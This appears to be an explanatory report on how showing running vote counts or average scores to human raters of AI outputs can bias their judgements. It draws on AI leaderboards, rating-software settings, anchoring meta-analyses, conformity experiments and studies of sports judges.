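# Effects of showing interim results to human raters of AI outputs

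## What interim results could a rater of AI outputs see?

Companies and researchers who build or test AI systems often ask people, called raters, to judge the systems' outputs. A rater might read an answer, listen to a synthetic voice or open a spreadsheet, then score it or choose between it and a rival output. An evaluation can need thousands of these judgements, which arrive over days or weeks. For most of that time there is an interim result, such as system A having won 62% of the votes so far or an answer having an average score of 4.3 out of 5. Whoever runs the evaluation can choose whether to show raters that result.

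Showing an eleventh rater the first ten raters' votes may make that rater more accurate, because the earlier raters may have noticed an error that the eleventh would miss. The same display may also make the combined result less informative, because a vote that partly copies the first ten adds less than an independent one would.

### Scores, choices and win rates

An item is what a rater judges at one time, either a single output or a pair of outputs. Raters usually score single outputs on a fixed scale. Researchers on synthetic speech, for example, average listeners' scores into a "mean opinion score", which relies on a small panel in a laboratory, according to the *Introduction* of TTS Arena, a public site that ranks text-to-speech systems. Visitors to TTS Arena instead hear two voices read the same line and pick the one that sounds more human. Under the rules in TTS Arena's *Voting*, they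 have to choose one. Other evaluations allow ties. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of voice systems by the data company Scale AI, codes each preference as 0 or 1 and each tie as 0.5.

The win rate is the share of its pairwise comparisons that a system wins, but published figures may also count ties. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work, reports that graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than a human expert's. That figure includes ties, so the strict win rate was lower.

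A plain win rate is also too high for a system that has mostly met weak opponents. Public sites therefore tend to fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength *s* and sets the chance that system *i* beats system *j* at

*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

A system of strength 3 should beat a system of strength 1 three times in four. The usual procedure picks the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. According to TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the result does not depend on the order in which the votes arrived. That is true of the calculation, but if the voters had watched the leaderboard while voting, the early votes would have influenced the later ones.

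These numbers matter to AI developers. The best-known comparison site is Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that every major lab uses Arena's leaderboard and that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena's *How It Works* explains to voters that the company also shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models.

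Researchers also use human ratings to check automatic graders. The grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If a tally had influenced the experts, the researchers would have been checking their grader against biased ratings. The experts disagreed with each other on nearly three in ten comparisons, which suggests that many were close calls that a displayed tally could influence.

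### The item tally, the system tally and the own tally

A running tally is a count or average of the judgements so far that people can see before judging ends. How it could affect a rater depends on what it counts. The three displays below are invented examples.

An item tally counts other raters' judgements on the same item.

> Item 214. Ten ratings so far: 8 prefer the left output, 2 prefer the right.

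A rater could see interim results in the software that companies use to review their own AI products. Braintrust, which sells such software, averages the reviewers' scores and shows the average as a percentage in the review panel. People who review earlier labels can also see item tallies. In Encord's labelling software, reviewers at a later stage see the labels of all the annotators before them. HumanSignal, the maker of the labelling tool Label Studio, lets a reviewer open a grid of all the annotations on a task, or review tasks in order of agreement, starting with the most disputed. Even without a count, a reviewer who knows the order knows that the annotators disagreed on the first tasks.

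A system tally pools votes across many items and shows how whole AI systems stand against each other.

> 400 comparisons so far. System A has won 62%, system B 38%.

Public leaderboards are ongoing system tallies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* lists each model's rank, number of votes and score, and TTS Arena refreshes its ratings as votes come in. Inside a company, a dashboard of current results is also a system tally. A project lead who posts "A is ahead, 62%" in the team chat has shown everyone a system tally too, even if the rating software hides it.

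An own tally contains only the rater's own earlier judgements.

> You have judged 20 pairs. You preferred system A in 13 and system B in 7.

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Arena Leaderboard* shows voters a personal ranking of the models after 10 submissions, and TTS Arena shows logged-in voters a personal leaderboard of the models they favour most. These tallies contain only the rater's own votes, so they cannot produce conformity with other raters. But a rater who sees that their votes favour one model over another by 13 to 7 might want to stay consistent, or might start favouring the other model to be fair.

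### What evaluators hide at present

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings, which excludes votes in the "Side by Side" mode, where users pick the models by name. After each vote the site draws new anonymous models, even within the same chat, so the names just revealed don't identify the models in the next comparison.

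Arena hides the models' names during voting but keeps its leaderboard public, so anyone can read the ranking before voting. According to the *Leaderboard Policy*, published under the site's former name, LMArena, a new model joins the leaderboard only once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. The leaderboard therefore leaves out the least reliable results, those from a model's first few dozen votes.

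Most research papers also hide models' names from raters. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues gave experts in the relevant occupation a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, masked the models' identities and randomised both the order of the comparisons and which answer appeared on the left.

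Papers use "blind" both for hiding who wrote an output and for hiding what other people thought of it. The second sense matters for running tallies, and a rating is blind in that sense if the rater gives it before seeing any other judgement or tally. Two papers from 2026 document something close to that. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, the annotators saw neither the model's identity nor any label or reasoning from the automatic judge they were helping to check. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, its two authors each scored the same 102 pairs without seeing each other's scores.

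Commercial software leaves more to the customer. Braintrust gives a reviewer a blank form for each new row and hides other people's scores and averages until the reviewer has filled in every score, so that the judgement "isn't anchored" to theirs. But reviewers with permission to update the project see everything from the start, and the averages remain visible to others in the logs and experiment tables. A stricter setting hides colleagues' scores in the review screen even after a reviewer has finished. An undated, apparently older Braintrust help page describes a version with no blind option, so the product seems to have moved towards hiding scores.

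LangChain's LangSmith software gives reviewers a queue of outputs to grade and shows each free-text answer only to the reviewer who wrote it. Notes between reviewers are off by default, but a team can turn them on, and another setting shows feedback an output has already received. Encord also hides annotators' labels from each other by default. Its optional "Show peer annotations" setting makes the other annotators wait until the first has finished, then lets them see that person's labels. Encord says this is meant to improve consistency, but copying would also make labels more consistent, and every later annotator would see the first one's mistakes.

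### Can the rater tell which system wrote which output?

An item tally shows which output on the screen is ahead. A figure such as "System A has won 62%" can sway a rater towards the left-hand answer only if the rater believes that System A wrote it.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that the two systems are equally good, and that on a share *d* of items a rater simply votes for whichever output looks like the leader's. Suppose also that the rater identifies the leader's output correctly with probability *q*. The leader's expected win rate from this rater is then

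0.5 + *d*(*q* − 0.5).

When *d* is 0.2, the leader stays at 50% if the rater can only guess which output is the leader's (*q* = 0.5). It rises to 54% if the rater is right 70% of the time, and to 60% if the rater sees the names.

Raters can identify a system by its name, or by a letter that always refers to it. LangChain's pairwise queues show "Run A" on the left and "Run B" on the right. If A always came from the same system, raters could soon learn to recognize that system by its letter. Random placement, as in *RPC-Bench*, prevents this.

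A model's style is harder to hide than its name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the content, and they concede that their experts may still have guessed which model produced an output. OpenAI's outputs often used em dashes, Claude's tended to use the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained to recognise which model had written a text. It was highly accurate, and shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy, which suggests that vocabulary alone reveals a lot about the source.

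That result comes from a classifier with a large training set, not a person reading one pair of answers, so it does not give a value of *q* for human raters. Still, a site that reveals the names after every vote gives its regular voters practice at matching styles to names. Anonymity probably lowers *q* considerably but leaves it above one half.

### How a number could change a judgement

Anchoring is the tendency for a number seen beforehand to pull a later numerical judgement towards it. For example, a rater who would have given an answer 3 out of 5 might give it a 4 after seeing an average of 4.6, even without believing that the average is right.

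Informational influence means following others because one takes their judgement as evidence. A rater who is unsure about a legal memo may reasonably suppose that the eight lawyers who preferred it noticed something the rater missed. Normative influence means following others to avoid standing out or drawing disapproval. This seems more likely in a team chat, under one's own name, than on an anonymous website.

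Herding means giving the same judgement as others when one's own evidence supports a different one, whatever the motive. Suppose a rater thinks the right-hand output is better, but sees 8 votes to 2 for the left and votes left. This is herding whether the rater did it out of modesty or embarrassment.

The most obvious harm to the combined result is a shifted average. If the first few scores happen to be high and later raters drift towards them, the final average will be too high. Drift can also make the spread artificially small, which is harder to notice. Suppose five raters, judging blind, would give 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, which averages 3.4. If each moved halfway towards that average, the scores would become 2.7, 3.2, 3.2, 3.7 and 4.2. The average would still be 3.4, but its standard error would drop from about 0.51 to about 0.25, so an analyst would report twice the precision although nobody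 had looked at the output again.

Raters can also come to share errors. Averaging works because one rater's mistakes tend to cancel another's, and mistakes that everyone has picked up from the same display do not cancel. The effective number of raters expresses the loss: it is how many independent raters would give a result as precise as the one obtained. For *n* raters whose errors all correlate with each other at *r*, it equals

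*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at only 0.1, a panel of 100 raters is worth about 9.

### An 8 to 2 lead between equal systems

In a hypothetical comparison, 100 raters each cast one vote for system A or system B, with the names in view. The systems are equally good, so a rater who judges blind is equally likely to vote for either. The raters may all see the same pair of outputs or 100 different pairs, and the vote count looks the same either way. After the first ten votes, A leads 8 to 2.

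Suppose 100 raters compare outputs A and B, each rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and the first ten votes split 8 to 2 for A. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, happens by chance about 11% of the time. If the remaining 90 raters vote without seeing the count, A should finish with about 53 votes, which is close to the true even split. If the count is on the screen, the eleventh rater sees "A 8, B 2" and cannot tell that luck alone produced it. That rater's vote then goes into the count that the twelfth rater sees.

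## Does a number seen first pull a rater's score towards it?

The eleventh rater might follow an 8 to 2 count because it shows what ten other people thought. But anchoring can happen even when a number contains no information. Psychologists have studied anchoring for over fifty years, mostly by asking people to estimate quantities they don't know.

### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

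The best-known demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

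The anchoring index expresses the strength of the pull. It divides the difference between the groups' median answers by the difference between their anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36.

An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. If everyone's answer is a weighted average of their own judgement and the anchor, the index is the weight on the anchor. With a weight of 0.36, a rater who would have given an answer 4 out of 10 would give it about 5 after seeing an average of 7.

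That example illustrates the effect but doesn't predict how raters will score AI outputs. Few people know how many African countries belong to the United Nations, whereas a rater can read the output on the screen and judge it directly.

### Three explanations

Suppose again that a rater would give an answer 4 out of 10 when judging blind, but first sees that its average score so far is 7. Psychologists disagree about how seeing that average affects the rater's score.

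Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect as insufficient adjustment. A rater who sees an average of 7 and thinks it too high moves down from 7 until a score seems acceptable. If anything from 3 to 5 seems acceptable, the rater stops at 5. After seeing an average of 2, the same rater would move up and stop at 3. On this account, a rater in a hurry should end up closer to the displayed average. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, objects that the explanation only suits implausible anchors, because someone who finds a 7 acceptable has no reason to adjust. This objection matters here because most averages on a rating screen will be plausible.

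A second explanation is that people selectively retrieve evidence that matches the anchor. To decide whether the answer deserves a 7, the rater looks for reasons it might, such as a clear structure or a well-chosen example. Those merits then come to mind more easily when the rater picks a score. If this is right, seeing the average should also make the rater's written comments more favourable and could affect a later choice between this answer and another.

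The third explanation, scale distortion, is that thinking about a 7 changes how the rater uses the numbers but not their opinion of the answer, so an answer they would have scored 4 gets a 5. If so, the rater's comments and any choice between two answers should stay the same, and the shift should fade once the rater has scored a few other items on the same scale.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the prediction that time pressure strengthens anchoring in four preregistered experiments with 898 participants. In one of them, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints of half or twice the true length. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km more after the high hints, although the two sets of rivers were about equally long. A time limit cut the median time for the task from 266 to 124 seconds, but the difference was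 about as large with the limit (1,629 km) as without it (1,507 km). None of the other three experiments showed that time pressure strengthened anchoring either.

That result weakens the adjustment account, but there is also evidence against selective retrieval, and the effect is much better established than any explanation of it. Röseler and colleagues consider selective retrieval already falsified by other researchers' experiments. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, concludes that its results fit adjustment, or an account based on noise in people's judgements, better than selective retrieval.

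### How large is the effect, and what weakens it?

The newest large meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect is 0.825 standard deviations, and it stays large after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person shown the high anchor would give a higher number than a random person shown the low one about 72% of the time. If raters' scores on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1, the two groups would differ by about 0.8 points.

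Standardised figures like this one can mislead, because they depend on how much people's answers vary. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a replication with a larger standardised effect than the original study but a smaller difference between the group averages. The results in the meta-analysis also vary far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on any particular rating screen.

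*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates smaller or absent anchoring effects with random numbers, numbers that people merely happen to see, and numbers that measure something different from what people are judging. An average score for the item on the screen has none of these weaknesses, because it is on the rater's own scale and concerns the same answer. A system tally such as "System A has won 62%" is on a different scale from a score out of 5, so it should be a weaker anchor, although it could influence raters in other ways. Incidental numbers, such as the 214 in "Item 214", probably matter very little. *Evidence against subliminal anchoring* (Röseler, Schütz and colleagues, 2021) reports two large replications that did not support the claim that numbers flashed too briefly to notice can act as anchors.

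The metastudy gives better evidence about causes, because its experimenters varied the conditions themselves instead of comparing studies that differed in many ways. Anchoring was weaker when the anchor was less informative and stronger when it was more extreme. People who felt they knew more about the subject showed less anchoring, which is somewhat reassuring about expert raters. Putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference, so moving the average to the previous screen is unlikely to prevent anchoring.

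Incentives for accuracy also had little or no effect on anchoring in the metastudy, although *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links them to weaker anchoring. The metastudy's design is better suited to settling this disagreement, and its finding is consistent with Tversky and Kahneman's result.

Both works report that attempts to counteract anchoring reduce it, but a simple warning may not be enough. In 2024, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated earlier experiments and reported in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* that neither a warning nor cognitive load (having another mental task to do) changed the strength of anchoring. The metastudy did find stronger anchoring under cognitive load, so the evidence on distracted raters conflicts.

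An evaluator cannot easily select raters who resist anchoring. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that the usual measures do not reliably distinguish more susceptible people from less susceptible ones.

### Experiments on judges and lawyers

Professional training may not protect expert graders, such as those in GDPval, from the influence of arbitrary numbers. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack report evidence for this from German lawyers in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), and Englich's review describes the procedures.

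In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that it had been generated at random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who had seen the higher demand gave longer sentences.

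The judges might not have believed that the number was random, so the researchers had another group, junior lawyers, roll dice and write the total on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The dice were loaded to give three or nine. Although 79% of the lawyers said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, those who rolled a nine gave longer sentences than those who rolled a three.

In a further experiment that tested the retrieval explanation directly, the lawyers thought of incriminating arguments more readily after a high demand than after a low one. This supports selective retrieval, but it is one experiment, and Röseler and colleagues cite later evidence against this explanation.

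The pull can be large. *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack) describes a study in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded a sentence of either 12 or 34 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. Dividing 8 by the 22 months between the demands gives an anchoring index of about 0.36, the same as for the wheel of fortune.

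These experiments were small, however. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) reports that the random-demand experiment had 39 participants and the dice experiment had 52. With so few people, the confidence intervals only just excluded zero. The participants also sentenced invented defendants from short written files, without hearing lawyers argue.

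Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.91 standard deviations when studies compared high anchors with low ones, and 0.58 when they compared an anchor with no anchor. The second comparison is closer to an evaluator's choice between showing an average and hiding it. Smaller studies tended to show bigger effects, which suggests that some weak results went unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the two figures to 0.62 and 0.40. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies on prices, also found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had suggested.

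Legal professionals anchored slightly less than lay people in both kinds of comparison, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The professional group also included law students. Expertise may help a little, but these studies give no reason to think it makes people immune to anchoring.

Many laboratory experiments ask participants to compare the anchor with their answer, as the wheel-of-fortune experiment did. Raters who only see an average on their screen aren't asked to do this. In the legal studies, though, numbers had clear effects even when nobody asked for a comparison.

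### When the number is informative

Those lawyers should all have ignored the dice, but a rater may have good reason to consider an average of ten ratings. If a rater's own score is 4 and ten others have averaged 7, moving up to 5 could be an anchoring error or a sensible response to the chance that the others noticed something. An evaluator who sees only the 5 can't tell which it was.

Random anchors are useful to researchers because any movement towards them is a mistake. A real tally should usually move scores further, and only part of that movement is a mistake. Showing the tally also implies a recommendation. As Englich explains, someone who asks whether a product costs more than a certain amount suggests that a reasonable price is close to it. A rater might similarly assume that the evaluator shows an average because it deserves attention.

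People seem to give some weight to how informative a number is. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and the metastudy both report weaker effects for less informative numbers. In legal studies, though, Bystranowski and colleagues found similar effects for relevant numbers, such as awards in similar cases (0.59), and irrelevant ones, such as a journalist's suggestion (0.52), when each was compared with no anchor. The difference was not significant. If raters are as poor at telling informative numbers from uninformative ones, they will follow an average of two careless ratings nearly as readily as an average of fifty careful ones. A tally deserves more weight when the earlier raters were accurate and judged independently.

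### Do reviewers stay anchored to their own first score?

An evaluator could ask for a blind rating first and show the tally afterwards, but the rater's own first score might then act as the anchor. Tversky and Kahneman found that people can anchor on numbers they have produced themselves. They gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, and both groups fell far short of the right answer, 40,320.

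Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, ran a randomised trial to test whether reviewers of scientific papers are swayed by a number they see first. They recruited 108 computer science researchers, nearly all of them PhD students, to review an invented paper about software that flags untrustworthy products, with its main result in an animated graph. Half of the reviewers saw the full animation and gave their scores once. The other half saw only the first frame, in which the software improved a score from 2.21 to 2.23 on a five-point scale. The full animation ended at 2.63.

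Once these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to notice a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. They then saw the full graph and could revise their reviews. Because the authors had not caused the fault, reviewers had no reason to mark the paper down for it. If they had fully taken the full graph into account, their revised scores should have matched those of the reviewers who saw it from the start.

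| Average score | Broken graph, first score | Broken graph, revised score | Full graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation, meaning the strength of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The gap in Evaluation scores closed completely. The gap in Overall scores shrank by about three quarters, and the remaining 0.13 points could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues therefore found no significant evidence of anchoring.

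But the Overall result is too imprecise to rule out a pull towards the first score. Scores varied more than the researchers had expected. The published variances give the 0.13-point gap a standard error of about 0.29, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.7 points. That range includes 0.52, the gap there would have been if nobody had revised an Overall score. The Evaluation scores are better evidence, because the first scores were clearly lower and the revised scores were not. They are evidence against a strong pull towards the first score, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

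Reviewers who lacked confidence may have been more attached to their first scores. Their revised Overall scores averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for unconfident reviewers who saw the full graph from the start. Each group had only 13 people, though, and Liu and colleagues treat this as an idea for future research.

The trial's reviewers also saw an objectively better result, whereas a tally shows other people's opinions. No other reviewer could see them change their minds, and Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewers might defend a first score more stubbornly if their peers could see it. The trial offers evaluators modest reassurance that someone who has committed to a blind score can still correct it when given a good reason. It does not test whether seeing an average of 7 before scoring pulls a rater's score towards 7.

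Experiments in real peer review give another reason not to assume large effects. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 published experiments and concludes that changes to the process often alter reviewers' behaviour without much altering their judgements. But Boudreau adds that judgements do respond to which information the process makes prominent, so a running tally could still affect ratings by making other people's opinions prominent.

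### From scores to votes

In nearly all of this research, people give a number, often by typing it into a box, and the format may matter. In another 2025 experiment by Röseler and colleagues, 290 people estimated distances between cities by clicking on a line that ran from 0 to 1,300 km, with the anchor marked on it. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the estimates by about 56 km, so people moved away from the anchor, possibly because a visible mark pushes nearby answers away. Scores may therefore not drift towards an average shown as a mark on a rating slider.

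On sites such as Arena, raters pick one of two texts without scoring them. Anchoring could still change the vote if the screen showed an average score for each text. Suppose a rater alone would score the left text 3.5 and the right text 4, but sees averages of 4.5 and 3.5. With a weight of 0.36 on the averages, the rater's scores become 3.86 and 3.82, and the vote switches to the left text.

More generally, if the weight on the averages is *w* and the averages differ by *G*, a vote switches when the rater's own preference in the other direction is smaller than

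*wG* / (1 − *w*).

In the example this is about 0.56 points, so a rater who preferred the right text by a full point would still vote for it. Anchoring should therefore change close votes but not clear ones. If scale distortion is the correct explanation, anchoring would change neither, because the rater's opinion of the texts would stay the same.

Röseler and colleagues also tested whether anchoring affects a choice between two options, apparently for the first time. They showed 60 people a grid of the letters b and d for two seconds and asked which of two numbers was the correct count of b's. Before some grids, people saw a hint such as "There are more than 15". The wrong option was nearer to the number in the hint, so anchoring should have led people to choose it more often. The researchers reported no significant effect, and noted that they had planned for 100 participants.

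Their published coefficients are more consistent with an effect than that conclusion suggests. They imply that, without a time limit, a typical participant was right about 59% of the time with no hint and 57% with one. With a one-second limit, the figures were about 64% and 55%. The drop under the time limit is, by a rough calculation, about three times its standard error. The researchers had not planned to test that drop separately, and a hint may distract someone who has only a second to answer. Still, the experiment is poor evidence that anchoring does not affect choices.

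Counting letters is also very different from comparing two essays. Research on annotators who see a suggested label first is closer to that task. An 8 to 2 vote count also differs from all these anchors because it gives no score for either text, so there is no obvious number to pull a rater's score towards. If the count changes votes, informational or normative influence is a more likely reason than anchoring.

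## Do judges move towards their colleagues' scores when they can see them?

Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how people respond to others' judgements, mostly with students and simple visual tasks. A few experiments used certified sports judges, who are much more like trained graders because they score one performance after another and their colleagues score the same ones.

### Estimates of a light that never moved

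Muzafer Sherif studied how people judge when they have nothing to measure against, using an illusion in which a stationary point of light seems to drift in a completely dark room. In the experiments reported in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), participants saw the light 100 times and estimated how far it had moved each time. People judging alone settled on a range of their own, somewhere between one and ten inches, according to the encyclopedia entry *Autokinetic Effect*. When people gave their estimates aloud with others present, the estimates converged.

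Sherif (1937) reported that each group formed its own norm and that its members kept to that norm when they later judged alone. *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* describes seven pairs in which one partner was secretly working with Sherif and kept to estimates agreed in advance. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, a planted participant who gave large estimates could raise the whole group's norm. The textbook also describes a 1961 experiment in which Jacobs and Campbell replaced the planted participant with newcomers. The group taught the newcomers its norm, which survived for five "generations" of participants.

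If rating projects work the same way, the habits of the first few annotators could persist after they leave. But Sherif's participants had almost nothing to base their judgments on except each other's estimates, whereas a rater can examine the output itself.

### Lines of obviously different lengths

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which groups of seven to nine male students said aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone made mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time. In each group, all but one of the students were working for Asch, and they all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The remaining student, who answered near the end, agreed with these wrong answers 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of the 123 students tested never did, while some did nearly every time.

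The pressure grew with the number of opponents only up to a point. Students gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. The rate then levelled off and was 31.2% against 15. If a count on a screen works similarly, "3 to 0" could have most of the effect of "15 to 0". It is far weaker evidence, because the first three votes all agree a quarter of the time even when two outputs are equally good.

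When one other person gave the right answer, the students made only a quarter as many errors as usual. Errors fell to 9% even when the dissenter chose a worse line than the majority. A rater who sees a count of 8 to 2 should therefore feel less pressure to agree with the majority than one who sees 10 to 0. An average score hides dissenters, so it may put more pressure on a rater than a full list of the scores.

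Asch also interviewed the students afterwards. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right, while some went along to avoid spoiling the experiment. Everyone who had yielded underestimated how often they had done so. An evaluator who asks raters whether a tally influenced them is therefore unlikely to get a reliable answer.

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments that used Asch's line-matching task, with 4,627 participants from 17 countries. On average, people gave the majority's wrong answer 29% of the time, or 25% in strict replications of Asch's design. Conformity in the American studies had declined since the 1950s. Across the experiments, conformity was higher when the lines were closer in length, which suggests that people rely on others more when the answer is less obvious. However, Bond and Smith included only experiments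 in which the rest of the group was present, and left out studies that told people how earlier participants had answered, as a running tally does.

The effect has persisted. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and placed each in a group with five planted participants. People gave the group's wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% of the time when they earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer.

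Franzen and Mader also asked five yes-or-no questions about politics, which are more like a choice between two good essays because they have no correct answer. 72% of the real participants said that trade unions should have more power after hearing the planted participants say so, compared with 29% after hearing them say the opposite. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Everyone heard the planted participants before answering, so the gap includes both the influence of hearing yes and the influence of hearing no. If the two were equally strong, each moved the answers by about 19 points.

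Paying people for correct answers does not reliably stop them from conforming. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues in which a reward roughly halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task but increased it on a hard one. They also describe two online experiments from 2020 in which Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people the most popular answer to each trivia question. Paying for correct answers made people choose the popular answer more often. Doing so is sensible for someone who doesn't know the answer, so a bonus for accuracy might make raters rely more on a tally when an item is difficult.

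### Evidence and approval

Asch's students may have believed the others, or they may only have wanted to avoid looking foolish. Deutsch and Gerard introduced the distinction between these two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). They gave Asch's task to 101 students and varied who could see the answers and what the students did before hearing the others. Each student went through 24 rounds in which the others all gave the same wrong answer. The lines stayed in view in half of these rounds, and students had to remember them in the other half.

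| Condition | Average number of errors that followed the group, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face, answering aloud | 7.08 |
| Behind partitions, pressing buttons | 5.92 |
| Behind partitions, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Behind partitions, after writing an answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Behind partitions, after writing an answer on paper they later threw away | 1.37 |
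| Behind partitions, after writing an answer on signed paper for the experimenter | 1.38 |

Partitions reduced the errors only modestly. Some students did not realise their answers were anonymous, so the partitions may have removed less normative influence than Deutsch and Gerard intended. Students behind partitions still made many more errors than people who do the task alone, which suggests some of them took the others' answers as evidence.

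Promising theatre tickets to every member of the five groups with the fewest mistakes more than doubled the errors. Seven of the 15 students in this condition said afterwards that they had felt an obligation to their group. A team bonus for accurate ratings could increase errors in the same way if team members can see each other's answers.

Students who wrote down their answer first made about a third fewer errors when they used an erasable pad, and over three quarters fewer when they used paper. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that paper worked better because students felt that others could see what they had written. Each condition had only 11 to 15 students, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is large. This result supports asking raters for their own rating before showing them a tally, at least on items where they can see the right answer without help.

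Students also followed the group more often when they had to remember the lines. Deutsch and Gerard argued that people who are unsure of themselves are easier to influence, but have less reason to trust others who they think are just as unsure. A rater who recognises a close call might therefore give a tally less weight, assuming that the earlier raters found it close too.

### Gymnastics, rope skipping and judo

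In sports such as gymnastics, judges may work with open feedback, meaning they see or hear their colleagues' scores after each performance. To test whether this makes judges conform, researchers randomly divided 23 certified Flemish judges of women's gymnastics into panels of up to five. All the panels scored the same 30 videotaped vaults, 15 in each of two phases. Some panels had feedback in both phases, some in neither, some only in the first, and some only in the second.

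In the first phase, scores varied less within panels that had feedback. In the second phase, the judges continued to conform after the feedback stopped.

The judges saw their colleagues' scores for a vault only after scoring it themselves, so they could not simply copy those scores. They must have applied what they had learned from earlier vaults to later ones. The same effect is possible with Braintrust's blank review form, because reviewers judge each item blind but can start the next one knowing how colleagues scored the last.

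*The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping* (Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues, 2006) used the same design with 27 certified judges, who also scored 30 videotaped performances. Feedback again made scores within a panel more alike in the first phase. The effect did not last once the feedback stopped, although Boen and colleagues note that it had lasted in earlier research on synchronised swimming.

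Judo judges see another score earlier in the process. The referee, who has higher status, gives a score first, and two judges must publicly correct it if they disagree. In the experiment in *Judges in judo conform to the referee* (2013), 20 certified Flemish judges scored two sets of 11 ambiguous video sequences. Each judge knew the referee's scores for only one set. In both sets, judges who knew the referee's scores deviated from them at least 10% less often than those who didn't. An earlier conference paper on the experiment, *Corner referees in judo conform to the head referee* (2012), suggests giving everyone an electronic device for entering scores without seeing the referee's.

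The judo arrangement is closer to showing a rater the tally for an item, because the judge sees a score for the sequence they are about to judge. But the referee's status and the need to disagree in public add pressure that an anonymous tally would not. The arrangement is closer still to showing an annotator a team leader's label. The gymnastics and rope-skipping judges saw the scores of colleagues with equal status, and only after giving their own.

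These experiments are small. Judges on a panel with feedback influence each other, so the number of panels matters more than the number of judges. If each panel had four or five judges, the gymnastics study had only about five or six panels, divided among four combinations of feedback. The results were in the same direction in all three sports, which makes the basic finding credible, but the size of the effect and how long it lasts are much less certain.

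### Why would the effect outlast the feedback?

The researchers concluded that the gymnastics judges had conformed because of informational influence. Once feedback stops, nobody on a panel can see whose score is out of line, so judges who had only wanted to avoid standing out could return to their earlier scoring. Those who had taken their colleagues' scores as evidence of what a vault deserves would have no reason to. By the same reasoning, Boen and colleagues attributed the conformity in rope skipping to normative influence.

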